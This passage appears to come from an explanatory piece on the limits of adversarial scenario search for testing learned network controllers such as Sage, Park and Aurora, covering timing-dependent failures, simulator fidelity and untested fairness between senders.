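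Limits on individual settings do not guarantee this. A link may plausibly have high loss or sudden drops in capacity, but both together at exactly the wrong moment may be very rare. ReGuard's search tends to produce such coincidences because it chooses each condition after observing how the tested controller is doing. For example, it can cut the bandwidth just as Sage starts to recover. BBR then faces the same sequence, even though it was timed to hurt Sage. A tester can check for this by shifting the changes by a second or two in either direction. If the gap disappears, it depended on the timing. A gap that survives is more likely to matter in practice, and one caused by Park's preference for a slow server should survive.

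Both methods are also limited to what the simulator or emulator contains. Hè and colleagues tested Sage with real Linux networking software on emulated links, and they tested Pensieve and Park only in simulation. Their score for Sage leaves out fairness between senders that share a link. This could matter for the 94% result, because a sender that ignores packet loss does well alone on a link but may crowd out others on a busy one. Sage's caution might look better in a test with several senders.

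A search can also find a "failure" that results from an error in the simulator and would not occur on a real network. Replaying the scenario on real equipment would expose such errors. Failures that the simulator cannot produce are harder to detect. Aurora's trouble on 1-millisecond links is an example, because its training simulator lacked the noise that probably caused it. Neither more episodes in that simulator nor a search over its settings would have revealed the problem.
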